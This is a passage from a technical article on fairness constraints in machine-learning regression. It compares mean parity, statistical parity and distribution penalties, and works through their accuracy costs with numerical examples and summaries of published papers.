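Remaining unfairness is the model's unfairness as a fraction of the ordinary model's. Lost accuracy is 0 for a model as accurate as the ordinary one and 1 for a model that is right half the time. For example, if the ordinary model is right 90% of the time, a lightly penalised model that is right 88% of the time has a lost accuracy of 0.05, and a heavily penalised one that is right 84% of the time has a lost accuracy of 0.15. The light penalty leaves 40% of the unfairness and the heavy one leaves 10%. Lower scores are better, and α is the weight on unfairness. With α at 0.5, the heavy penalty scores better, at 0.125 against 0.225. With α at 0.1, the light penalty scores better, at 0.085 against 0.145. The user still has to decide how much fairness is worth, but does so once, by choosing α between 0 and 1, instead of separately for every group.

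The user also has to choose how to combine the groups' gaps into one figure. Nakamoto and colleagues try an average weighted by group size, an average that counts all groups equally, and the maximum. In the running example, with the advantaged group as the reference, the other groups trail it by 25 and 15 points, and the three figures are 17.5, 20 and 25. In their application to kidney patients, ten values of α and these three methods gave 30 versions of the score but only five distinct sets of weights. One weakness is that the score counts no unfairness for a group that has overtaken the reference group, so only the loss of accuracy discourages overshooting.

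Wang and colleagues recompute the weight λ at every training step instead of fixing it. λ multiplies the average loss rather than the disparity, and the algorithm makes it large enough that reducing the disparity does not work against reducing the average loss. They apply this to the variance of losses, but a developer could probably apply it to the mean gap too. Such a rule reduces the disparity where doing so lowers accuracy little or not at all, and leaves any part of the gap that can only be closed by lowering accuracy further.

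## What equal averages do and do not guarantee

When people receive something in proportion to their scores, mean parity guarantees that each group receives the same average amount. For example, if a city pays every household a grant of €10 per point, groups with equal average scores get the same amount per household. Similarly, in a lottery where each person's chance of winning equals their score, the groups have the same expected share of winners. But most lenders and employers compare the score with a cut-off, so a group's average score can be a poor guide to the share of its members who get the loan or job.

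Equal average scores do not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose half of group A scores 0.3 and half scores 0.7, while everyone in group B scores 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so any penalty on the mean gap is zero. An employer with a cut-off of 0.6 selects half of A and nobody from B. If the employer lowers the cut-off to 0.4, it selects all of B and still only half of A. When scores run from 0 to 1 and a group averages 0.5, anywhere from 0% to 83% of its members can reach a cut-off of 0.6. The maximum occurs when 83% score exactly 0.6 and the rest score 0.

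Groups can differ in spread without anyone intending it. A model with little useful information about a group, perhaps because its members have short credit histories, gives them all similar scores near the group's average. If two groups both average 51 on the 0–100 scale, with bell-shaped scores and standard deviations of 10 and 20, a cut-off of 60 admits 18% of the first group and 33% of the second. A cut-off of 80 admits 0.2% and 7%, so a very selective employer would pick almost nobody from the first group, about which the model has less information.

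### When equal means are enough

Wei and colleagues prove that disparity in means never exceeds disparity in distributions. They measure disparity in means by adding up how far each group's mean is from the overall mean. They measure disparity in distributions by adding up each group's Wasserstein-1 distance from the whole population, which is the smallest average distance the group's scores must move to reproduce the population's distribution. The inequality holds because moving scores by 5 points on average cannot change their mean by more than 5 points. If A and B are equally large, the disparity in means is 0 and the disparity in distributions is 0.2.

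Mean parity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for statistical parity, and achieving statistical parity always sacrifices at least as much accuracy as achieving mean parity. Between two groups, the two kinds of disparity are equal if one group is ahead at every rank, so that its best member outscores the other group's best, its median member outscores the other's median, and so on. The disadvantaged and advantaged groups in the running example meet this condition if both have bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 15. Their distributions are then 25 points apart, as are their means, and shifting each group's scores until the means match makes the distributions match too.

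The two conditions also coincide when the model outputs the decision itself, coded as 0 or 1. A group's average is then its selection rate, and there is nothing else about the distribution to equalise. Wei and colleagues state this for two groups, but the same reasoning works for any number. The reasoning doesn't apply to predicted probabilities, so a developer who equalises average probabilities and then applies a cut-off can end up with the selection rates of A and B.

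### Zero covariance and unequal selection

The covariance limits of Zafar and colleagues have the same weakness, because they equalise the groups' average distance from the decision boundary, not the share of people on the favourable side of it. Schwendinger, Schwendinger and Vana (2022) give a real example in *Holistic Generalized Linear Models*. They used Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, which about a quarter of the people in it did. They divided people into six groups by sex and race, and left both attributes out of the model's inputs. They gave each group its own covariance limit, then tightened the limits step by step.

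With every covariance at zero, Schwendinger and colleagues still found that the rate of positive predictions for people other than white men was only about 0.6 times the rate for white men, below the 0.8 they cite as a rule of thumb. They measured this on the data they had trained on, so the constraint itself allowed the gap, rather than failing to carry over to new people.

Such a gap can be large. Suppose one group of ten people has nine at a signed distance of −1 from the boundary and one at +9, while another group of ten has nine at +1 and one at −9. Both groups have an average distance of 0, so the covariance is zero, but the model accepts 10% of the first group and 90% of the second.

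Training can even favour this kind of solution, because log loss falls slightly when the model becomes more confident about someone it already classifies correctly. If a borrower who repaid moves from a distance of 4 to 9, the loss for that borrower falls from 0.018 to 0.0001 and the group's average distance rises, but the decision stays the same. A flexible model can therefore close part of the gap in averages without accepting anyone new.

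A relaxation is an easier condition that developers use in place of the one they want, usually because the original is hard to optimise. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) show that models can satisfy many existing relaxations and still be "surprisingly unfair". They propose a training problem that is strongly convex, meaning it has a single best solution, and prove guarantees for the fairness of that solution. A developer who keeps an ordinary covariance limit should at least compute the selection rates at the cut-off the organisation will use.

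### Objections to statistical parity itself

Equal selection rates (statistical parity) don't guarantee fair treatment either. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) describes several ways to treat a group badly while meeting statistical parity. These objections apply to mean parity too, because every model with statistical parity also has mean parity.

Equal averages do not stop an organisation from deliberately selecting badly from one group. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 20 of them qualified, and a firm must interview ten from each. It invites ten qualified applicants from the group it prefers and ten random applicants from the other, of whom about two are qualified. The interview rates are equal, but most of the second group's candidates do badly, and the firm can later cite their results as a reason not to consider that group.

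Bad choices can also come from ignorance. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the majority's go into economics. A recruiter who knows only the majority's habits looks for economists in both groups, and may hire equal shares of each but still miss the minority's best people. Statistical parity for a group also does not imply parity for its subgroups. A malicious advertiser could exploit this by showing an advert to equal shares of two groups, but choosing people who are likely to respond in one group and people who are not in the other.

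One reply to the case of deliberate sabotage is that a parity penalty gives nobody a reason to do it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) analyses an institution that maximises its own utility minus a penalty on the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. The paper proves that the best policies are threshold policies, which accept people in each group from the highest score downwards. As the penalty weight rises from zero, the best policy moves from maximum utility towards full parity, but the institution never gains by passing over a higher-scoring candidate for a lower-scoring one in the same group.

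This reply holds when an institution wants good candidates and has informative scores. It is weaker when the scores predict poorly for one group, as with the recruiter who looks for economists. Ordinary training penalizes such errors, but the loss is averaged over everyone, so even large errors on a group that makes up 2% of the data barely change it. A group-aware model could learn that engineering degrees signal talent in one group and economics degrees in the other. Where the law or company policy requires a group-blind model, the developer may have to accept some of these mistakes.

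The examples show that parity is insufficient, but it could still be worth requiring as one condition among several. An auditor who compares both the selection rates and the share of qualified people selected in each group would catch the sham interviews. Dwork and colleagues prefer to require that a model treat individuals similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. That rules out the sham interviews directly, but somebody has to define who counts as similar, which is often what people disagree about.

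### Large changes for individuals

*Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) examines how individual predictions change when a fair model replaces an ordinary one. The fair model uses the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which limits differences between the groups' whole distributions of predictions. One dataset covers 1,994 American communities, grouped by whether they have a white majority. The model predicts the number of violent crimes per 100,000 people, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

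With a tolerance of 0.01, the disparity between the distributions fell from 0.485 to 0.063. The average prediction fell by only 0.063, but one community's prediction fell by 0.722 and another's rose by 0.125. Ruf and Detyniecki warn that an insurer could not change its prices like this, because customers whose prices rose steeply would go to a competitor.

The largest fall and the largest rise probably have different causes. The largest fall shrank to 0.024 as Ruf and Detyniecki loosened the tolerance to 0.23, so it seems to come from the parity constraint. The largest rise was still 0.125 at that tolerance, even though the constraint had almost no effect on disparity. Perhaps the ordinary linear model predicted a negative crime rate for that community, and the fair method, which keeps scores between 0 and 1, raised it to zero.

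Changes were smaller for predictions of law students' grades. With the same tolerance, the largest rise was 0.123 and the largest fall was 0.058. On the Adult data, some predictions rose or fell by nearly the full length of the scale, but these changes are weak evidence about parity because the supposedly fair model had a larger disparity than the ordinary one in most of the comparisons. Something other than fairness must have driven many of the changes.

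Mean parity can disrupt individual scores less than full parity does. A group-aware model can reach mean parity by shifting every score in a group by the same amount. Full parity also requires the groups' distributions to have the same shape, so the model may have to move scores at a group's extremes a long way while barely changing those in the middle.

Ruf and Detyniecki suggest ways to soften the changes afterwards. An insurer can cap every increase, at zero if necessary, but the customers whose increases it cancels return to their old prices. It can also squeeze all changes into a range such as −0.1 to 0.1 and then shift them so they average zero, which leaves total revenue the same. On the Adult data, this made the predictions more accurate and somewhat less fair.

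### Lowering the better-off group's scores

Parity only requires the averages to be equal, and does not set the level at which they meet. In the running example, a group-aware model could bring all three groups to the disadvantaged group's 40, to the overall mean of 51, or to the advantaged group's 65. If a lender approves everyone above 60 and each group has a standard deviation of 15, the results are as follows:

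| Common average | Added squared error | Approved in every group |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 185 | 9% |
| 51 | 64 | 27% |
| 65 | 260 | 63% |

With an equal average of 40, the disadvantaged group's approval rate stays at 9%, the same as without a penalty, while the other two groups' rates fall from 25% and 63%. Philosophers call this levelling down. Because nobody gains from it, many regard it as a decisive objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

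Training on squared error does not lead to that outcome, because moving every group's average to the overall mean adds the least error. This lowers the advantaged group's scores by 14 points, and the lender's overall approval rate falls from 30% to 27%. To avoid lowering any group's scores, the lender would have to raise every group's average to 65, which adds four times as much error and requires many more loans. If the lender can only make a fixed number of loans, the choice of level makes no difference, because only the order of applicants matters and moving one group up changes it in the same way as moving the others down.

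Other training methods can push scores or decisions down overall. For instance, a model can meet a covariance limit by moving the advantaged group towards rejection instead of moving the disadvantaged group towards acceptance. A developer can detect this by reporting each group's selection rate before and after the penalty, not just the gap between them.

Lowering scores is easier to defend if the advantaged group's scores were too high, for instance because supervisors had rated its members too generously. It can also benefit the people scored, as when the score is a price. One of Ruf and Detyniecki's methods lowers every fair price by the largest increase that any customer would otherwise face. Nobody pays more than before, and the disparity stays the same because all prices fall by the same amount. If the scores in the running example were premiums, this method would bring every group's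 average to 40 and reduce the insurer's revenue per customer from 51 to 40.

A different kind of levelling down concerns how well a model works for each group. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling down in computer vision*, found that existing fairness methods made image classifiers worse for all groups. Performance became more equal because it fell most for the groups on which the classifiers had performed best.

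### A penalty on whole distributions

If equal averages are too weak, a developer can penalise differences between the whole distributions. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* does this by comparing people's scores in pairs. Each pair gets a similarity, which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as the scores move apart. The penalty is then

ln(average similarity within group 1) + ln(average similarity within group 2) − 2 × ln(average similarity between the groups)

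The penalty is zero when the two distributions are the same, and grows as people's scores become less similar to the other group's than to their own group's. For groups A and B, it is 0.43 if the similarity between scores that are d apart is exp(−d² / 2w²) and the width w is 0.2. The paper sets w to the median distance between two people's scores, which is 0.2 here if the groups are equally large. With a width of 1, the penalty would be 0.0008, because scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would count as nearly identical. A badly chosen width can therefore leave almost unpenalized the same differences that a penalty on means misses.

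In the paper's experiments, a neural network trained with this penalty had a smaller parity gap than one trained with a penalty on the mean gap in four of six comparisons. Their accuracies were within a percentage point of each other each time. The difference in parity gap was largest on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, where the gap between racial groups was 1.8 points with the new penalty and 8.7 points with the penalty on means. On Adult, with gender as the attribute, the penalty on means had the smaller parity gap, at 1.3 points against 2.4. But it also more than doubled the gap in true positive rates compared with the ordinary network, while the new penalty reduced that gap by 73%. The paper also proves that its measure is never larger than a more common one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, when both groups have bell-shaped scores. This is weaker support for the measure than the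 experiments, because a lower value on a different measure does not imply less disparity.

### Parity at a cut-off or in the tail

Some recent work instead requires parity only where it affects decisions. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* notes that pay transparency rules in the EU and Britain use medians and quartiles, and that American audits of lenders compare approval rates. Its method adjusts an existing model's scores and lets the developer set what share of each group should score above a given threshold.

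Suppose the lender wants 30% of every group to score above 60. The smallest change that achieves this is to move the people already closest to the threshold. In the disadvantaged group, everyone between 48 and 60 moves to just above 60, and in the advantaged group, everyone between 60 and 73 moves down to 60. Everyone else keeps their score. Selection rates are now equal, but the gap between the groups' averages has only shrunk from 25 points to about 21. A model can therefore select groups at equal rates even though their average scores are far apart, and the reverse is also possible, as with A and B.

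A small change in the cut-off can undo this parity. If the lender later raises the cut-off to 61, it approves 8% of the disadvantaged group and 30% of the advantaged group, because the people who moved to just above 60 no longer qualify. The paper warns that badly chosen thresholds may hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution, and that organisations could use the method for superficial compliance. It recommends publishing the thresholds and testing how the results change with other thresholds.

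Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require parity at every score above a threshold. Their examples are a hospital that monitors its highest-risk patients and a housing office that helps the applicants at the top of its list. People in the lower part of their group keep their scores, capped at the threshold. Each person in the upper part gets the average of the scores at their rank in every group, weighted by group size.

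In the running example, the threshold is 60 and the upper part contains the top 30% of each group. Someone at the 90th percentile scores about 59 in the disadvantaged group, 69 in the general group and 84 in the advantaged group. The method moves all three scores to 70. If the lender then raises the threshold to 61, it approves 25% of every group, so parity still holds. The developer can fix the size of the upper part in advance or let the method choose the size that adds the least error.

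On three real datasets, Le Nhat and colleagues found that error rises and overall disparity falls as a lower threshold extends the constraint to more of the distribution. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* also describes a 2025 method by He and colleagues that imposes parity on a chosen range of scores during training. The two 2026 methods instead adjust scores after training, which requires knowing each person's group. The 1991 ban would apply to an American employer who used them to adjust test scores by race or sex.

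## The cost in regression

Under squared error, the best unpenalised model gives each person the average outcome among people with the same inputs. A model that scores someone t points away from that average adds t² to that person's expected squared error. The excess error of a penalised model is therefore the average squared distance between its scores and the best unpenalised model's. The most accurate way to reach parity is to change the scores so that this distance is as small as possible.

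### Equal averages when the model knows the group

A group-aware model could raise a group's average by 10 points by raising every member's score by 10, which adds 100 to the group's average squared error. It could also get the same average by raising half the members by 20 and leaving the rest unchanged, which adds 200. The average squared move equals the square of the average move plus the variance of the moves, so moving everyone by the same amount adds the least error.

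A penalty of λ times the share-weighted between-group variance shrinks each group's distance from the overall mean from d to d / (1 + λ). Every group thus moves by a fraction λ / (1 + λ) of its original distance, and averaging the squared moves gives

excess error = (λ / (1 + λ))² × original between-group variance

In the running example, where the original variance is 64, the formula gives these results:

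| λ | Widest gap | Between-group variance left | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 64 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 41 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.6 | 41 |
| Full parity | 0 | 0 | 64 |

Halving the gaps adds a quarter as much squared error as closing them completely. Closing the first 5 points of the widest gap adds 2.6 to the squared error, while closing the last 5 points adds 23, about nine times as much.

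Adding 64 to the mean squared error is more noticeable when the ordinary model predicts well. If that model's mean squared error is 400, its typical error is 20 points, and full parity raises it to 21.5. If its mean squared error is 100, full parity raises the typical error from 10 points to 12.8.

The formula also assumes that the ordinary model is right on average within each group. If the model underestimates a group's outcomes by r points on average, raising the group's scores by t changes the group's mean squared error by t² − 2rt. Any increase smaller than 2r makes the model more accurate.

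### The quadratic frontier

Wei and colleagues prove that the excess error follows the same curve in the more general regressions they study. If C is the excess error at full mean parity, a model that keeps a fraction α of every group's original deviation has an excess error of

(1 − α)² × C

The proof uses their result that the best such model is a mixture, with weight α on the ordinary model and 1 − α on the equal-means model. Each of the mixture's scores is 1 − α of the way from the ordinary model's score to the equal-means model's score, so its average squared difference from the ordinary model is (1 − α)² times the equal-means model's. For both models, this average squared difference equals the excess error, because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with any change the model family allows. The argument works for any family whose members can be added and rescaled, such as linear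 regressions on a fixed set of features.

The errors of these two models therefore determine the whole fairness–accuracy frontier. If the ordinary model has a mean squared error of 400 and the equal-means model has 480, keeping half of each gap gives an error of 420, and keeping a fifth gives 451.

C depends on the data and on what the model can do, but it has two upper bounds. Wei and colleagues get one by removing the ordinary model's parity-violating component without refitting the rest. Refitting can only lower the error, so C is at most the mean square of the removed component. The other bound comes from predicting the overall mean for everyone. This leaves no gaps between the groups' average predictions, and its excess error is the variance of the ordinary model's scores, so C is at most that variance.

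### Making whole distributions equal

In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) show in two steps how a group-aware model can reach statistical parity with the least loss of accuracy.

First, suppose the common distribution is fixed and each group's scores have to move to match it. The average squared move is smallest when the people in each group stay in the same order. If a group's two members score 40 and 60 and the target scores are 50 and 70, keeping the order moves each person by 10, for an average squared move of 100. Swapping them moves one person by 30 and the other by 10, for an average squared move of 500.

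Second, if the order within each group is kept, people at the same rank in different groups must all receive the same score. The best score is the mean of their original scores, weighted by group share, just as the mean outcome is the best prediction for people with identical inputs. Doing this at every rank produces the common distribution.

This distribution is a Wasserstein barycenter. The Wasserstein-2 distance between two distributions of scores is the root-mean-square gap between the scores of people at the same rank. The barycenter has the smallest average squared distance to the groups' distributions, weighted by group share. That average is the minimum increase in mean squared error needed to achieve statistical parity. The theorem assumes that each group's scores have a smooth density, so that ties do not matter.

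Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the result with salaries. Suppose 20% of candidates belong to a minority, and the market salary at some rank is €30,000 for minority candidates and €40,000 for majority candidates. Both should get 0.2 × 30,000 + 0.8 × 40,000 = €38,000. Each minority candidate gains €8,000 and each majority candidate loses €2,000, but there are four majority candidates for each minority one, so the total payroll is unchanged.

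When scores are bell-shaped, the price has a short formula. Take two groups with shares p and 1 − p. Someone z standard deviations above their group's mean is at the same rank as someone z standard deviations above the mean in the other group, so the gap at that rank is the gap in means plus z times the gap in standard deviations. Across ranks, z averages 0 and z² averages 1, which gives

excess error = p(1 − p) × [(gap in means)² + (gap in standard deviations)²]

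The first part is the increase in mean squared error from mean parity, and the second is the further increase from making the spreads equal. Suppose two equally large groups have means of 45 and 55 and standard deviations of 10 and 16. Mean parity adds 0.25 × 100 = 25 to the error. Statistical parity adds 0.25 × (100 + 36) = 34 and gives both groups a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 13. In the running example, both groups have a standard deviation of 15, so either kind of parity adds 64.

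Along with its extra 9 points of squared error, statistical parity changes individuals' scores unevenly. Under mean parity, everyone in the lower-scoring group gains 5 points. Under statistical parity, a member two standard deviations above the group's mean goes from 65 to 76, while a member two below goes from 25 to 24. About the lowest-scoring 5% of the group lose points, because people at the same rank in the other group score even lower.

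To apply the method, a developer trains an ordinary model and then adjusts its scores, using people's features and groups but not their outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues add a tiny random number to each score to break ties. They prove that, however bad the ordinary model is, the largest difference between two groups' shares below any cut-off is on average at most 6 / √(N + 1), where N is the number of people in the smaller group's sample. This limit is about 6 percentage points for 10,000 people but 30 points for 400, so the guarantee on parity is weak for small groups, although the actual difference may be much smaller.

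Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, gives a reason to prefer adjusting predictions after training over building fairness into training. Under some smoothness conditions, adjusting a good ordinary regression achieves the best possible worst-case rate at which estimation error falls as data grow, provided the adjustment is easier to learn than the regression itself. Developers can then put their effort into the ordinary model.

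Such simple results depend heavily on squared error. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) notes that explicit solutions for statistical parity are mostly limited to squared loss and, in some settings, log loss. A hospital that considers it worse to underestimate demand for beds than to overestimate it would train on a different loss, and would probably have to find its frontier numerically.

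### Going part of the way to statistical parity

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, let the developer keep some of the original unfairness. They measure unfairness as the average squared Wasserstein-2 distance of the groups from their barycenter, and cap it at a fraction α of the ordinary model's. The best model is again a mixture, with weight √α on the ordinary model and the rest on the fully fair one. Its excess error is

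(1 − √α)² × price of statistical parity

Setting α to 0.5 halves the unfairness and adds about 8.6% of the error that removing it entirely would add. Because unfairness here is a squared distance, halving it still leaves 71% of every gap. In the example with means of 45 and 55, the gap falls from 10 to 7.1 points and the error rises by 2.9. Halving the gap requires setting α to 0.25, which adds a quarter of the error that closing it completely would add, as in the formula of Wei and colleagues. The two results describe the same curve, but one measures unfairness as a squared distance and the other as a plain distance.

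A small squared distance also guarantees rather little about decisions. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that it limits the differences between groups' selection rates at every cut-off, but their bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the squared distance, so halving the bound requires a squared distance 16 times smaller.

People in the same group keep their order at every level of α. If each group's weight is its share of the population, the overall average also stays the same. Chzhen and Schreuder allow other weights, which change who has to move. Suppose a minority with 10% of the population averages 40 and the majority averages 60, with equal spreads:

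| Weights | Common average | Added squared error per person |
|---|---|---|
| By population share | 58 | 36 |
| Equal | 50 | 100 |
| Inverse to population share | 42 | 292 |

Weighting by share moves the minority's average prediction almost all the way to the majority's, while inverse weights move the majority's almost all the way to the minority's. The last column counts every person equally, so it necessarily favours weighting by share. Someone who wants the two groups' errors to count equally has a reason to accept inverse weights.

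More data does not remove the error added by narrowing the gaps between groups. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that the excess error of any method that reliably meets the cap is at least the larger of the usual estimation error from limited data and (1 − √α)² times the original unfairness. In a linear model, the estimation error is roughly the noise variance times the number of features plus groups, divided by the number of people. With a noise variance of 400, 47 features, three groups and 1,000 people, it is about 20, up to a constant factor. Halving the gaps in the running example adds 16, so in a small dataset the error added by narrowing the gaps can be hard to distinguish from estimation error.

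### Three limits on the distance between groups

A developer can instead set a tolerance in points. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* limits the distance between the score distributions of every pair of groups and compares three measures of that distance: the average gap across ranks, the root-mean-square gap, and the largest gap at any rank.

For two groups, the paper splits the excess error at each rank into two parts. One is the squared change in the groups' weighted average score. The other is p(1 − p) times the squared change in the gap between them. Changing the weighted average adds error without bringing the groups closer, so the best model leaves it alone and only shrinks the gap. How it does so depends on the limit. The example with means of 45 and 55 and standard deviations of 10 and 16 gives these gaps with a tolerance of 5 points:

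| What the limit applies to | Effect on the gap at each rank | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | 2.3 | 10 | 17.7 | 0 |
| Average gap | Subtract 5.9, stopping at zero | 0 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 7.4 |
| Root-mean-square gap | Multiply by 0.43 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 11.1 |
| Largest gap | Cut to 5 if larger | 2.3 | 5 | 5 | 14.3 |

The limit on the average gap reduces accuracy the least, but it leaves the best-scoring members of the two groups almost 12 points apart. An employer who hires only from the top would still see much of the original disparity. The limit on the largest gap works best for that employer, but it reduces accuracy almost twice as much. The last two limits leave the same gap between the groups' averages, about 4.3 points, so reporting only averages would hide the difference between these limits.

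If the groups have equal spreads, the gap is the same at every rank and all three limits produce the same model. All three also keep people in order within their group.

With more than two groups, the method limits the largest gap by finding, at each rank, the best position for an interval as wide as the tolerance. It moves any group's score outside the interval to the nearest edge, then re-sorts the scores if necessary. In the running example, with a tolerance of 12.5 and equal spreads, the interval at the median runs from 46.25 to 58.75. The disadvantaged group gains 6.25 points and the advantaged group loses 6.25. This adds 15.6 to the squared error, slightly less than the 16 added by halving every gap, because the general group's scores don't change.

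### Small changes for everyone or equality for some

Penalties also raise the question of whose predictions change. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) compares two penalties on the difference between two groups' distributions of predicted scores. One is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. The other is the total variation distance, which is the share of one group's distribution that isn't matched by the other group's at the same scores.

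In a group-aware model, the Wasserstein penalty multiplies the gap at every rank by p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + λ). Everybody moves the same fraction of the way to the barycenter. Total variation gives no credit for moving two people closer together unless they end up with exactly the same score. The best model under that penalty pairs people across the groups and either merges a pair completely or leaves both scores alone. It merges them when

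p(1 − p) × (gap between the two)² ≤ λ

Suppose two groups have two members each, with scores of 40 and 50 in the first group and 44 and 70 in the second. A Wasserstein penalty with λ = 0.25 halves the score gap between people at the same rank. The scores of 40 and 44 move to 41 and 43, and the scores of 50 and 70 move to 55 and 65. The gap between the groups' averages falls from 12 to 6, and the mean squared error rises by 13.

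A total variation penalty with λ at 25 merges pairs up to 10 points apart. It gives the first pair a common score of 42 and leaves the second at 50 and 70. This adds only 2 to the squared error and gives half of each group an exact match in the other, but the averages still differ by 10 because the second pair is still 20 points apart.

Generali Lince and colleagues connect the Wasserstein penalty with egalitarianism, because everyone shares in reducing the inequality, and the total variation penalty with sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is that people have enough. The second label fits loosely, because sufficientarians care most about people below some threshold, whereas the total variation penalty equalises whichever pairs are closest, at the bottom or at the top. It also treats similar people very differently. With λ at 25, two people 10 points apart each move by 5, while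 two people 10.1 points apart don't move at all. The Wasserstein penalty seems the better choice for an organisation that wants to reduce large disparities.

### When the model may not use the group

A group-blind model can only raise one group's scores by raising the scores of everyone who resembles its members. How much this costs depends on how strongly people's features reveal their group. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, use a measure that is, up to scale,

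Δ(x) = P(group 1 given x) / p − P(group 2 given x) / (1 − p)

Here x stands for a person's features and p for group 1's share. Δ is positive if the features are more common in group 1, negative if they are more common in group 2, and zero if they are equally common. For example, suppose the groups are equally large and neighbourhood is the only feature. If neighbourhood A is 80% group 1 and an equally populous neighbourhood B is 20% group 1, Δ is 0.8 / 0.5 − 0.2 / 0.5 = 1.2 in A and −1.2 in B.

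The price of mean parity follows in three steps:

1. The mean gap of any group-blind model is the average of score × Δ(x) over the whole population. The first part of Δ turns this into the average score in group 1, and the second part subtracts the average in group 2.
2. Moving one person's score by t changes that average in proportion to t × Δ(x) and adds squared error in proportion to t². The cheapest way to close the gap is therefore to move everyone in proportion to their own Δ, by −c × Δ(x) for some number c.
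3. If the ordinary group-blind model has a gap of G, these moves close it when c = G / E[Δ(X)²], where E[Δ(X)²] is the average of Δ² over everyone. Their average square is c² × E[Δ(X)²].

Together, these steps give

excess error = G² / E[Δ(X)²]

If the features reveal the group perfectly, E[Δ(X)²] is 1 / (p(1 − p)), and the formula gives the same increase in mean squared error as for a group-aware model, p(1 − p)G². The less the features reveal about the group, the more closing a gap of a given size increases the error. The increase still cannot exceed the variance of the ordinary model's scores, because features that reveal little about the group cannot produce a large gap.

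Suppose the ordinary model's scores average 40 in neighbourhood A and 60 in B, and that group membership doesn't improve predictions once neighbourhood is known. Four-fifths of group 1 live in A and four-fifths of group 2 live in B, so group 1 averages 44 and group 2 averages 56. A group-aware model closes this gap of 12 by moving each group's scores by 6 points, which adds 36 to the mean squared error. A group-blind model has to raise everyone in A by 10 points and lower everyone in B by 10, which adds 100. The fifth of group 1 who live in B therefore lose 10 points, although the policy is meant to help their group, and the fifth of group 2 who live in A gain 10.

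*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) finds that when models do not see the group, the added error still depends quadratically on the share of the gap they keep. Keeping half the gap in the neighbourhood example adds 25 to the error. For linear models, the paper connects mean parity with LEACE, which edits the features so that none of them correlates with group membership. The linear models that can be built from the edited features are exactly those with a mean gap of zero, so ordinary least squares on these features finds the one with the lowest error.

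A given λ also has less effect on a group-blind model. If λ multiplies the share-weighted between-group variance, the fraction of the gap that remains is 1 / (1 + λR), where R = p(1 − p) × E[Δ(X)²]. R is 0 when the features carry no information about the group and 1 when they determine it completely. In the neighbourhood example, R is 0.36, so a λ of 1 reduces the group-blind model's gap from 12 points to 8.8, whereas it would halve the gap in a group-aware model.

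Statistical parity is harder still when the model isn't given each person's group. Divol and Gaucher show, for two groups, that the best model depends on two numbers per person, the ordinary prediction and Δ(x), and that in general it has no explicit formula. Generali Lince and colleagues describe it as a matching that pairs people whose features are typical of one group with people whose features are typical of the other, and gives both members of a pair the same score. The prediction moves further for the person whose features more strongly indicate their group. If one person has a prediction of 40 and a Δ of 1.2, and the other has a prediction of 60 and a Δ of −0.4, both get a score of 55, so the first prediction moves three times as far as the second.

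People whose Δ is zero keep their ordinary score, so the model can change the order of people even within one group. Someone with a prediction of 45 and a Δ of zero stays at 45, and the person who started at 40 overtakes them. Features unrelated to the outcome can affect the score just because they help identify the group. Divol and Gaucher conclude that a group-blind model of this kind applies disparate treatment indirectly. In the neighbourhood example, banning group membership as an input also almost triples the loss of accuracy from making the averages equal.

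Developers now have practical algorithms for this case. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) presents a method that adjusts an existing model using data without outcomes. According to Generali Lince and colleagues, this method's predictions are partly random and limited to a grid of values. Their own algorithm estimates Δ for each person, solves the matching problem on a sample, and trains a final model to reproduce the matched scores for new people. It can also move the groups only partway to parity, using either of their two penalties.

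### Why guessing the group fails

Guessing each person's group from their features and treating the guess as the truth can leave a gap between the groups' average scores. In the neighbourhood example, the developer would label everyone in A as group 1 and everyone in B as group 2, then apply the group-aware adjustment of 6 points. Scores would then average 46 in A and 54 in B. Since a fifth of each group lives in the other neighbourhood, group 1 would average 47.6 and group 2 52.4, leaving a gap of 4.8 points.

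The developer could instead require parity between the guessed groups, but Generali Lince and colleagues construct a case in which this fails too. On a scale of 0 to 100, with two equally large groups and a model that already predicts outcomes perfectly, the scores are distributed as follows:

| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 80% | 0% |
| 50–75 | 0% | 60% |
| 75–100 | 20% | 40% |

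The best guess is that anyone scoring below 50 is in group 1 and anyone scoring above 50 is in group 2. Adding 30 points to every score below 50 and subtracting 20 from every score above it equalises the guessed groups with the least loss of accuracy, spreading both evenly between 30 and 80. The real groups remain unequal, with 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 now scoring above 55. Group 1's average started 35 points below group 2's and ends up 5 points above it, because group 1's many low scorers gained 30 points each, while group 2's members between 50 and 75 dropped to between 30 and 55.

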